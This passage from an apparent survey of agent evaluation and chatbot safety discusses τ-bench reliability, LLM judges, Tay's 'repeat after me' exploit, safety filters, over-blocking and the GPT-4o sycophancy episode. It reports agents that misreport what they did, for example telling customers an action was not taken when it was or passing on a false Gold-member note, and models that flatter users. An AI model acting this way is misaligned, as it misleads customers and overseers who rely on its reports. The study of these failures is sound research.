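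Pass^4 and Pass@4 show how unevenly GPT-5's failures were spread across the retail tasks, which its average success rate of 79% does not. Its Pass^4 was 58% and its Pass@4 was 92%, so it succeeded in all four attempts at 58% of the tasks, in none at 8%, and in some at the remaining 34%, where its success rate was about 62%. If every task were equally hard and failures were independent, it would succeed all four times at only 39% of tasks (0.79⁴) and fail all four times at almost none.

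Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. GPT-4o's failures did too, since its Pass^8 in retail was about 25% and independent failures would have given 2%. Developers can find the tasks that always fail by testing each one a few times, though some of these may fail because their answer key is wrong. The unpredictable third is more troublesome, because one successful test of such a task is weak evidence that it will succeed for the next customer.

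### Successes that conceal violations

Cao and colleagues then examined the conversations that had passed. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking (from the Chinese company Moonshot) and Mistral-Large-3 (from the French company Mistral) four times on each task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the business rules, the answer key and the full log of each conversation, and marked any of the four kinds of error, as well as any case where the agent ignored a customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. A passing conversation counted as clean only if it had none of these six faults.

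The first four rows of the table give the share of all airline conversations in which the judge found each kind of error.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 16% | 23% | 64% |
| False statement about the rules | 12% | 19% | 51% |
| False claim about an action | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| Misreported data | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| Success by the benchmark's check | 60% | 48% | 40% |
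| Clean success | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Pass^4 by the benchmark's check | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| Pass^4, clean successes only | 18% | 6% | 2% |

In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% and its Pass^4 from 58% to 24%. Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Mistral below Kimi. Across both domains, 27% to 78% of successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model.

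In one of GPT-5's successes, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The conversation passed because the answer key required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. The colleague would have had good reason to believe the note and pay her compensation she was not entitled to.

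### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of the other two models. Language models tend to favour their own output, so GPT-5 may have missed more violations in its own conversations than in theirs. Its lead over them is therefore the least reliable part of the result.

The researchers checked the judge's work by reading all 131 airline successes it had marked, and they agreed that 124 contained a real violation. With those corrections, the share of concealed violations in airline successes is about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral, so false alarms made little difference. But the researchers knew that the judge had marked every conversation they were reading, and they did not report a similar check of the unmarked ones. The check therefore provides little evidence about violations that the judge missed.

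Some of the marks also reflect the test itself. In one conversation, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking instead. She accepted, but the program playing her ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to book. The judge marked the missing booking as a violation. If the agent had made the booking, which the rules allowed, the database would no longer have matched the answer key and the conversation would have failed. (The agent had also tried to transfer her after she refused a transfer, which was a real fault.)

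Another problem is that a single violation disqualifies a success regardless of severity, so two very different conversations can count as equally corrupt. In one, the Mistral agent charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to pay $69. In the other, the Kimi agent told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be changed, but did not mention an exception for cabin upgrades.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt automatic evaluators. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of them by hand without seeing any automatic verdict. When these labels were weighted to represent the full set, 68.8% of conversations complied with the business rules, so a program that always answered "compliant" would be right that often. Four automatic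 evaluators, including an LLM judge with and without the rules in its prompt, were right 59.5% to 67.2% of the time. The gap could be due to chance because so few conversations were labelled, but none of the four did better than the constant answer.

The judge in the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, was far too lenient. It passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark's own scoring failed. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a non-cancellable booking, and the judge passed all 11. It gave the same verdict on a second reading 98% of the time, so repeating the judgement would not have exposed the problem.

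GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, made different mistakes. Without the rules in its prompt, it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had found correct in every respect. The result with the rules is more worrying for Cao and colleagues, because their judge, GPT-5, was also a strong model that had the rules. If GPT-5 was as strict as Sol, many of its marks would be wrong.

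The manual check found 2 false alarms among GPT-5's roughly 90 clean airline successes, a rate of about 2%. At that rate, four clean conversations in a row would all be free of false alarms about 91% of the time, so false alarms can't explain the fall in Pass^4 from 44% to 18%. The dispute therefore depends on whether the researchers read the marked conversations correctly, which independent readers who don't know the judge's verdicts could settle.

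Annotators might not agree with one another, though. Im and the second annotator, from the same organisation, at first agreed on whether a conversation complied only 65% of the time. They then adopted a narrower criterion, under which a conversation complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, which is still weak after accounting for chance agreement (a κ of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Under this criterion, a false statement about the rules need not affect compliance, so Im's figures and those of Cao and colleagues partly measure different things.

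A 2026 study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, supports the basic finding with lower numbers. In that study, 8% to 17% of the commands that changed the database broke a rule even though the final state was correct. Concealed violations are thus well established, but their measured frequency depends heavily on who counts them and how they define a violation.

### Rules with more than one reading

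People may disagree about compliance because the rules are unclear. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026), who also led the earlier study, examined the rules of τ²-bench clause by clause. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a rule that a competent employee could read in more than one way.

One of these ambiguities would affect the passenger with the unchangeable cheap fare. The rules forbid changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket but let every customer change cabin. They do not specify whether she may upgrade to ordinary economy and then change her flight, or whether an agent may cancel her ticket and book a new one to get round the ban. Yao and colleagues had used cancelling and rebooking as an example of a good solution. An agent could defend either refusing or helping, but the answer key accepts only one.

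GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of attempts at the seven ambiguous airline tasks. Removing those tasks raises its overall airline score only from 60% to 64.5%. They account for about a quarter of its failures (19 of 80), so most failures need another explanation. Deciding which readings are defensible is also a matter of judgement.

The retail rules had two small gaps, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks. Once an order is changed, its status changes too and the tools reject further changes, so the agent never reaches the unclear case. Ambiguous rules had no measurable effect on retail scores, yet GPT-5, Kimi and Mistral had hidden violations in about 27%, 56% and 76% of their retail successes. Ambiguity is therefore a poor explanation for the retail violations, though it may explain some of the airline ones, such as the incomplete statement about basic economy.

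The benchmark's maintainers have since released τ³-bench, which revises 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. They changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys but left the rules unchanged. For two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrading, the new keys require opposite answers. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the rules instead, which would settle every task that depends on the clause.

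### Newer models

GPT-5 and the two models tested alongside it are no longer the strongest available. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used only the 26 airline tasks without known faults and ran each five times. To measure consistency, they took the share *p* of successful attempts at each task and averaged

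$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so this measure of consistency needs to be reported with accuracy.

Consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results also varied when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Overall reliability on τ-bench improved moderately over the two years, but more slowly than accuracy. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, though an LLM judge also counted these violations.

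*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models by having them build a customer service agent, which then took the τ³-bench tasks. Each model built three agents independently, and its score for a task was the lowest of the three agents' scores, averaged over repeated trials. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored up to 68%, Claude Opus 4.8 55% and GPT-5.5 38%. In a banking domain, where the agent has to search a large collection of documents for the rule that applies, the best result was 24%, and no other model exceeded 4%. These scores combine skill at building an agent with the agent's own performance, so they are not success rates for the models as agents, but they suggest that finding the right rule is much harder than applying one that is already in the prompt.

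### What a correct end state leaves out

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four open-weight models serve customers of a simulated bank. The models were small enough for a bank to run on its own computers. For the main results, Huyut used code instead of LLM judges to score all 3,120 conversations from the log of executed actions and the wording of the messages. The code counted forbidden actions separately from refusals to take actions the rules required. The models handled 87% to 92% of cases correctly, depending on how Huyut connected them to the rules and tools.

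The models rarely broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance, but they often broke rules that required counting days. For example, a customer could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, so the agent had to work out from two dates whether that period had passed. Across all set-ups, the agent handled only 67% to 71% of the loan withdrawal cases correctly. Having a second copy of the model review each action made no difference in these cases, presumably because it miscounted in the same way. A few lines of code would do the subtraction without error.

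In an exploratory analysis, Huyut also compared the forbidden actions with what the agents told their customers. In 26% of violations, the agent carried out the action and then told the customer that it had not. For example, an agent might process a late withdrawal but write that the deadline had passed, so a manager who read only the messages would see a polite and correct refusal. Two LLM judges made the comparison and a person checked it blind, so the percentage is less certain than the main results.

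A database check would catch that withdrawal, but it missed the false note about the Gold member because the agent changed nothing in that case. A matching end state is good evidence that the agent made the intended changes and no others, but it doesn't show that the customer agreed to them, or that the agent described the rules correctly and gave her the right departure time. A reviewer who read only the messages would also have missed the false note, because the Gold member's real status appeared only in the lookup result. To find both errors, a reviewer needs the complete log, including every command and its result, and business rules clear enough to check it against.

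## Controlling topic, tone and safety in open-domain conversation

An airline can compare its agent's messages with the booking database and the business rules. In open-domain conversation, users may bring up anything, and there is no meaning representation to compare a reply with. Whether a reply does harm also depends on what came before it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user called old people gross and wrote about making fun of them, and BlenderBot replied, "Old people are gross, I agree." If BlenderBot had replied only "I agree", which is harmless after a remark about the weather, a filter that read the reply alone would have found nothing wrong with it. The filter has to judge the conversation *c* and the reply *r* together.

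People also disagree about which replies are unacceptable, so a chatbot's failure rate depends on the standard its designer adopts. When Xu and colleagues had human judges rate BlenderBot's replies to users who were trying to provoke it, the judges found something wrong with 45% of the replies but thought that most people would object to only 12% of them.

### Three kinds of harm

Dinan and colleagues divide the harms of open-domain systems into three types. One is the *instigator* or *Tay effect*, in which the system itself produces harmful content, named after a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages in 2016. Some content is harmful only to a particular audience. For example, the chatbot Alana read out a newspaper item about Santa Claus being dead, which matters only if a child is listening.

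In the *yea-sayer* or *ELIZA effect*, the system agrees with a user's harmful message or otherwise responds to it badly. (This differs from the earlier use of "ELIZA effect" for users crediting a program with understanding.) When a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's later chatbot Zo replied "Heck women:(".

The *impostor effect* is unsafe advice in a situation where mistakes are dangerous, such as a medical question, a fire or a user's intention to harm themselves. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Siri setting an alarm for the participant who had asked about alcohol and OxyContin.

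They also note that these problems are not restricted to neural systems, and their examples support this. Siri's reply was probably a filled template, and Alana was reading out a journalist's text. Weizenbaum approved every word of ELIZA's "Please go on", but it could still encourage a user who has just written something hateful.

The types need different remedies. Dinan and colleagues think that better data and models could reduce the first type, but that the other two require a system to recognise what kind of situation it is in. They cite a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser, in which a network trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abuse. Estimates of the share of users' messages to chatbots that are abusive range from 5% to 30%.

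### How Tay produced its messages

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, disputed the usual explanation that Tay learned racism from the people who talked to it. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), he found that users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since 11:00 without much success. At about 16:50 someone discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions had appeared on the board.

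Thomas guessed that this was a handwritten rule left over from development, since such a command is unlike the rest of Tay's chat. In AIML, the language of A.L.I.C.E., the rule would take a single category with the pattern `REPEAT AFTER ME *` and a template that returns whatever the star matched. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, another blog post, quotes Thomas's later conclusion that Tay's rules came from A.L.I.C.E.'s library or a similar one, and treats it as proven. But Thomas had no access to Tay's code. He also withdrew another claim, that Tay reused the repeated text in other conversations, when he could find no example of it.

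The rule gave users complete control over the output and probably produced many of Tay's worst messages, but it does not explain every offensive reply. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes two replies about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one transphobic, and notes that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either. Thomas found another unprompted reply, which linked the comedian Ricky Gervais's atheism to Hitler. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Microsoft had designed Tay to incorporate text from its conversations with users. Tay reportedly resembled XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes XiaoIce's main chat component as a combination of neural generation and retrieval, which selects existing sentences. Tay's unprompted offensive replies could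 have come from either method, so the episode is weak evidence about neural generation.

Tay had some protective rules, including fixed replies on a few controversial topics such as Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. But Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racial slurs. Such a filter would have stopped the crudest messages, whichever component produced them.

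### Changing what the model learns

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of making a chatbot safer. Their results are dated, and current error rates will differ, because the networks had at most 2.7 billion parameters and learned conversation mainly from Reddit, without today's training to follow instructions. The comparison is still useful because the same team tested methods that act at different stages.

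*Filtering* removes offensive text before training. Without it, an automatic classifier flagged 15.9% of a 400-million-parameter model's replies to Reddit messages. This fell to 5.8% when the researchers removed every training example in which the classifier flagged either the reply or the preceding conversation. Removing all posts by users who had more than 12% of their posts flagged discarded 70% of the data, compared with 30% for the first method, and only lowered the rate to 11.1%, apparently because many generally inoffensive people are occasionally offensive. Neither filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

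The main weakness of filtering is that it leaves the model without examples of how to respond to abuse. These networks often copied parts of the user's message, so a model without such examples might repeat an insult. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the offensive examples but replaced their replies with a polite change of subject, which they called "baking in" safety. The share of acceptable replies to people trying to provoke the chatbot rose from 55% to 76%.

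*Control tokens* are labels that a program attaches to each training example, such as "safe", "calm" or "hostile". After training, the operator chooses a label, and the model generates text like the examples with that label. The classifier flagged 16.1% of a small model's replies when no label was set. Adding the single token "safe" reduced this to 6.1% and "calm" to 3.8%, while "hostile" raised it to 81.4%.

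The labels did not make the model's replies to hostile users more acceptable. In the provocation test, judges accepted 60% of the "calm" replies and 62% of those from the same kind of model with no label. A chatbot can still agree with a bigoted user in a calm tone. The "hostile" label reduced acceptable replies to 21%.

### Changing the choice of words

The simplest control during generation is a list of forbidden words. When Xu and colleagues blocked the words on one such list, they disappeared from BlenderBot's replies to Reddit messages, but the share of replies that the classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%. A second list reduced it to 7.9%. The model still produced offensive sentences from permitted words.

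*Guided decoding* judges the developing sentence. In one version, a classifier estimates, for each possible next token, the probability *C* that the reply will be acceptable if the model uses it. The software then multiplies the two probabilities and rescales:

$$P'(y_t) \propto P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; C(y_{\le t}, x).$$

Suppose a user complains about their neighbours, and the model has produced "Your neighbours sound". For the next word, it gives "subhuman" a probability of 50%, "noisy" 30% and "tired" 20%. If the classifier's estimates for these words are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95, the new probabilities are about 10%, 53% and 37%. The offensive word is less likely but still possible, and an error by the classifier would affect the choice of words.

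Guided decoding requires extra computation for every token. Xu and colleagues did not test it themselves, but they describe a 2019 method by Dathathri and colleagues as slow and cite a comparison in which that method did not necessarily do better than control tokens. A 2020 method by Krause and colleagues needed much less computation. Also in 2020, Gehman and colleagues found that further training on inoffensive text worked better than the controlled generation methods they tried.

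### Checking the finished reply

An output classifier checks the whole reply before the user sees it. If the classifier flags the reply, the program instead sends a *canned response*, a sentence written in advance. Xu and colleagues also ran the classifier on the user's message. Their canned response was either a vague apology or an offer to change the subject to one drawn at random from a list of 1,087 topics. For example, the program offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan with the user who found old people gross.

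Three people judged each system's replies in 180 conversations where crowd workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. In a separate test, other crowd workers read ordinary chats with each system and with plain BlenderBot, and picked the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The last column shows how often the system changed the subject in ordinary chats.

| System | Acceptable under provocation | Preferred to BlenderBot | Subject changes |
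|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – | – |
| Baked-in subject changes | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Offence classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Both classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, with topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Output classifiers protected BlenderBot better than any other method in the study. The best single classifier was trained on about 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers provoked chatbots, and it almost never interrupted an ordinary chat. Part of its lead comes from training on data that the researchers had collected the same way as the test data. The difference between 94.4% and 96.6% is also only four conversations out of 180 and could easily be chance.

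The test conversations were fixed in advance, so they did not include people who adapt their messages to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. No method described here stops all such people.

A classifier also detects only the kind of harm it has learned to recognise. Xu and colleagues ran the offence classifier on conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, and it flagged fewer than 10% of the examples. Those conversations weren't necessarily harmful, but the classifier could also miss a polite request for a drug dose, because the request contains nothing offensive. A bad answer to that request would be an example of the impostor effect. The topic classifier, which was built to detect such requests, found 71% of the examples about medical advice, so it would have let more than a quarter through to the model.

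### Over-blocking and blandness

A strict filter will also block harmless replies, and when unsafe replies are rare, most of its interventions can be mistakes. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a classifier catches 95% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it catches 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and blocks 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its canned responses replace a harmless reply. Loosening the filter blocks fewer harmless replies but lets more unsafe ones through.

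Xu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in models with baked-in safety by varying how often training used the examples with a canned apology. With the lightest weighting, the model apologised in reply to 17% of Reddit messages, and the classifier flagged 4.5% of all its replies. The heaviest weighting reduced flagged replies to 0.4%, but the model apologised 83% of the time. Many of the Reddit messages were offensive, so some of this caution was justified. In polite conversations, the same model apologised in only 2.3% of replies.

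Users may notice the blandness. When people chose between plain BlenderBot and a version with the baked-in apology, only 40% preferred the apologetic one. The version that changed the subject got 46%, close enough to half that the difference could be chance. The topic classifier, which interrupted ordinary chats most often, got 37%. However, the system that combined it with the offence classifier interrupted just as often and tied with BlenderBot at 50%. Xu and colleagues could not explain this, so how much the blandness bothers users remains uncertain.

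Facebook's next generation of chatbots had the same difficulty. BlenderBot 3 kept a safety classifier as a second safeguard. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes teaching the model itself to give a canned response to unsafe messages, and then having to discourage it from giving that response in safe conversations.

Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that common datasets for training hate-speech classifiers associate features of African American English with toxicity. A filter trained on these datasets may block harmless remarks by speakers of that dialect more often than equally harmless remarks by others.

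The best wording for a canned response depends on the designer's goal. Dinan and colleagues report one study in which avoiding the subject was the most successful way to stop users from repeating an offence. In experiments by Chin and colleagues, people enjoyed talking to a chatbot more when it responded to abuse with an apology that acknowledged feelings. Either reply could be quite wrong for someone who has just mentioned suicide. It would also be wrong to offer that person a topic from Xu and colleagues' list, such as Piccadilly Circus, so crisis replies need separate rules.

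### Preference training and the GPT-4o update

Developers now do much of this work by *preference training*, which adjusts the network so that replies with higher ratings become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. After training on examples of ideal replies, the model writes responses to prompts, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Unlike a separate filter, this training can teach the model to respond differently to the same words in different contexts, and it doesn't interrupt the chat with a canned sentence. However, the designer controls the replies only through the scores.

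In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring responses to look preferable to human evaluators without improving them. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, which is an example of the yea-sayer effect.

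OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. A user plans to spend her savings on a weak business idea. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the second signal has weight *w* and the first 1 − *w*, the total scores are

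$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8 - 0.4w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5 + 0.4w.$$

The candid reply scores higher when *w* is below 0.375. At *w* = 0.2 it scores 0.72 and the flattering reply 0.58, while at *w* = 0.5 it scores 0.6 and the flattering reply 0.7. Training can start to favour flattery even if neither signal contains an error about the business.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably pushed the model towards flattery during training.

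OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI's statements are good evidence that preference training can damage a model's behaviour while standard measurements improve, since the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing account of its own release. Neither statement reports how often the model flattered users. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so the episode does not show how sycophantic its current models are.

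### System prompts and internal steering

A system prompt is the easiest way to control an LLM's topic and tone. An operator can write "Discuss only cooking, and be friendly but brief", and the instruction takes effect within minutes, without any training. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on the Sunday before the withdrawal, which it described as a way to reduce much of the harm quickly. Restoring the older model took about another 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much the new prompt helped, but it still replaced the model, which suggests that the prompt was not enough.

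Cheng and colleagues' formality tests, described earlier, suggest that a prompt may control tone only loosely. The researchers requested formality as a number in the user's messages, and an instruction such as "be friendly" in the system prompt may well work better. Still, an operator who needs a particular tone should measure the tone of the replies, because the model may not follow the prompt.

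Topic instructions are also difficult to write because ordinary conversation crosses topics. A user of the cooking assistant might ask how much alcohol remains in a stew because she is taking medication. The question is about cooking, but a wrong answer could harm her. Designers have to anticipate such overlaps when they list permitted topics, much as ELIZA's designer had to anticipate users' phrases when choosing its keywords.

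*Activation steering* acts inside the network. The activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A developer collects many replies that have some trait, such as warmth, and many that lack it, records the activations at one layer for both groups, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a list of numbers *v*. During a conversation, software adds a multiple of it to that layer's activations *h*:

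$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive α should make replies warmer and a negative one colder. The operator can fix α for a whole conversation, as with a control token, but doesn't need to retrain the model. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that uses another company's LLM over the internet usually doesn't have. If α is too large, the text deteriorates.

Dathathri and colleagues' 2019 method was an early relative of this one. It was slow because it used a classifier to compute a new adjustment to the activations at every token, whereas adding a fixed *v* takes almost no computation. The 2019 method had mediocre results against control tokens, but it used a different procedure on much older networks, so those results are not a fair measure of steering in current LLMs. But steering adds the same *v* whatever the user has written, so added warmth could suit a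 user whose father has died and be harmful for one announcing a plan to steal. For harms that depend on context, developers would need something else to decide when to steer.

### Drift and agreement in long conversations

An operator may want a chatbot to keep a role for an hour, for example that of a strict language tutor who always replies in Spanish and corrects every mistake. *Role drift* is a gradual departure from such a role. The tutor might start to leave mistakes uncorrected, then switch to English because the user does.

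Older chatbots could lose a role simply because the conversation had grown too long. Xu and colleagues trained their models on at most 128 tokens of conversation at a time. If each message had 20 tokens, the minimum length for BlenderBot's replies, a role described at the start would be cut off after about six messages.

Current LLMs can usually keep the system prompt in their input throughout a conversation, but its share of the input shrinks as the conversation grows. If the tutor's instructions take up 500 tokens and each exchange adds 300, the instructions are 62% of the input after one exchange and 4% after 40. The prompt's influence need not shrink in proportion, because the network does not weigh every token equally and developers train it to favour the system prompt. But the input also includes the model's own earlier replies. Once the tutor has ignored three mistakes, the most probable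 continuation may be to ignore a fourth. Friedman and colleagues' small networks behaved similarly when they used their own previous replies to choose the next ELIZA template.

Xu and colleagues found that when crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots, the odds of an unacceptable reply rose by about 15% with each further message. A 5% chance would grow to about 18% after ten more messages. They attributed the increase to the workers learning a particular chatbot's weaknesses during the conversation. The chatbot's own drift may have contributed, but the data can't separate the two. The increase would presumably be smaller for users who aren't trying to provoke anything, and these chatbots are too old for the figure to apply to current LLMs.

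A cleaner way to test for drift would be to ask a chatbot the same question at the start of a conversation and again after 10, 20 and 40 ordinary exchanges, with many repetitions at each point, and count how often the reply keeps to the role. The system prompt must stay the same throughout. Many of the tests that developers run before a release consist of single questions, so they cannot detect drift.

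Agreement can build up in the same way. A user who thinks her colleagues are plotting against her may mention it in every message, and each sympathetic reply becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next one. A reply that would be merely kind on its own may be the tenth in a row to accept her suspicion. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

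Ordinary code can repeat the instruction in the input every few messages, which may help keep the tutor speaking Spanish, and it can check the language of each reply. A check for whether the chatbot should have agreed with the user about her colleagues is much harder to write, because nothing in the conversation shows whether she is right.

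## False statements in open-domain conversation

Many statements in open-domain conversation concern public facts that a reader can look up, such as a footballer's year of birth, rather than private matters, such as a user's suspicions about her colleagues.

ELIZA made very few false statements, because DOCTOR's templates mostly ask questions or return the user's words. A neural model generates an answer to almost any question, and nobody reviews the answer before the user sees it.

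A single reply can also contain many claims. In a 2026 test described below, two annotators found more than 120 checkable claims in ten replies, about twelve per reply. As with slots, a low error rate per claim can therefore lead to a much higher error rate per reply.

### Three kinds of factual error

The most obvious errors contradict facts about the world. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a user mentions that Thierry Henry is one of their favourite footballers. BART, a network with 400 million parameters, replies that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Henry is French and was born in 1977.

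Another kind lacks support in a document that the speaker was supposed to use. The same researchers quote a conversation about Elvis Presley in which one person, who had Wikipedia passages to use, wrote that their grandfather had heard Elvis sing "Hound Dog" live in Memphis. This may well be true, but no encyclopaedia article could confirm it.

A system can also contradict its own earlier turns, an error that a user can spot from the transcript alone. For example, BlenderBot once claimed to be a teacher, and it would have contradicted itself if it had later told the same user that it worked as a nurse. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape et al., 2022) lists both hallucination and inconsistency among the obstacles to using neural chat in practice. The chatbot it describes, which talked to users of Amazon's Alexa, ended each stretch of free neural chat after five turns because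 the quality fell quickly.

A reply can be supported by its source and still be false. One of Shuster and colleagues' systems looked up Thierry Henry in a copy of Wikipedia and described him as the current manager of Monaco. The copy supported this, but Henry had left the job by the time they published their paper.

### Unsupported claims in the training conversations

Around 2020, researchers often trained chatbots on conversations that they had paid people to hold about a supplied text. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked how closely people had kept to the supplied text in three of these datasets: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat.

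Two linguists compared 200 replies from each collection with the text that the writer had seen. They labelled a reply as supported if the text backed everything in it, and as fully or partly hallucinated if it did not. They used separate categories for vague replies, such as "Sounds good", and for *uncooperative* replies, which the text supports but which do not fit the conversation. The linguists agreed closely on Wizard of Wikipedia (κ = 0.89).

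For each collection, they then labelled 200 replies to its test conversations from three networks trained on it. GPT-2 received the text and the conversation as one sequence, while DoHA processed them separately. CTRL was GPT-2 with control tokens that steered it towards objective, supported sentences. The table gives the share of replies that were fully or partly hallucinated.

| Source of replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
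|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

In all three collections, more than 60% of the human replies contained something that the text did not support. Four crowd workers labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found unsupported content in 74.4% of them. The gap between 62% and 74.4% is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably used different standards for what counts as unsupported.

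Dziri and colleagues counted true statements as hallucinated if the text lacked them, so these percentages do not measure how often the replies were false. The counts also include opinions and personal stories, which made up 51% to 62% of the human hallucinations, depending on the collection. Such remarks are normal in conversation between people, and the text for a Wizard of Wikipedia reply averaged only 27 words, which left little to talk about. However, a network trained on these replies learns to make false claims about itself, such as having a favourite song or a grandfather in Memphis.

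Dziri and colleagues concluded that models amplify the fault, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is strong for GPT-2 in all three collections but weaker for the other models. Of those, with 200 replies per sample, only DoHA's increase on TopicalChat is clearly larger than chance, and CTRL's increase on CMU-DoG amounts to a single reply. The researchers suggested several causes, including random sampling of words and early mistakes leading to later ones, but left testing them to future work.

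CTRL's low figure also came with many uncooperative replies. They made up 42% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, mostly because it copied large parts of the text without adapting them to what the user had written. Today's LLMs learn from far more than these collections, so the percentages don't apply to them, but a model can still gain accuracy by giving replies that don't help the user.

### Looking facts up

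A developer can reduce a model's reliance on what it absorbed in training by having it look facts up, a method called *retrieval*. In the systems that Shuster and colleagues tested, one network turns the conversation *x* into a list of numbers $q(x)$, which acts as the search query. Another has already turned every passage *z* in Wikipedia into a list $d(z)$ of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

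$$\text{score}(x, z) = q(x) \cdot d(z).$$

It takes the passages with the highest scores, often five, and attaches each one to the conversation. The generator then writes the reply with these passages in its input. In a version called RAG-Token, the passages vote on each token, weighted by how relevant the retriever considers them:

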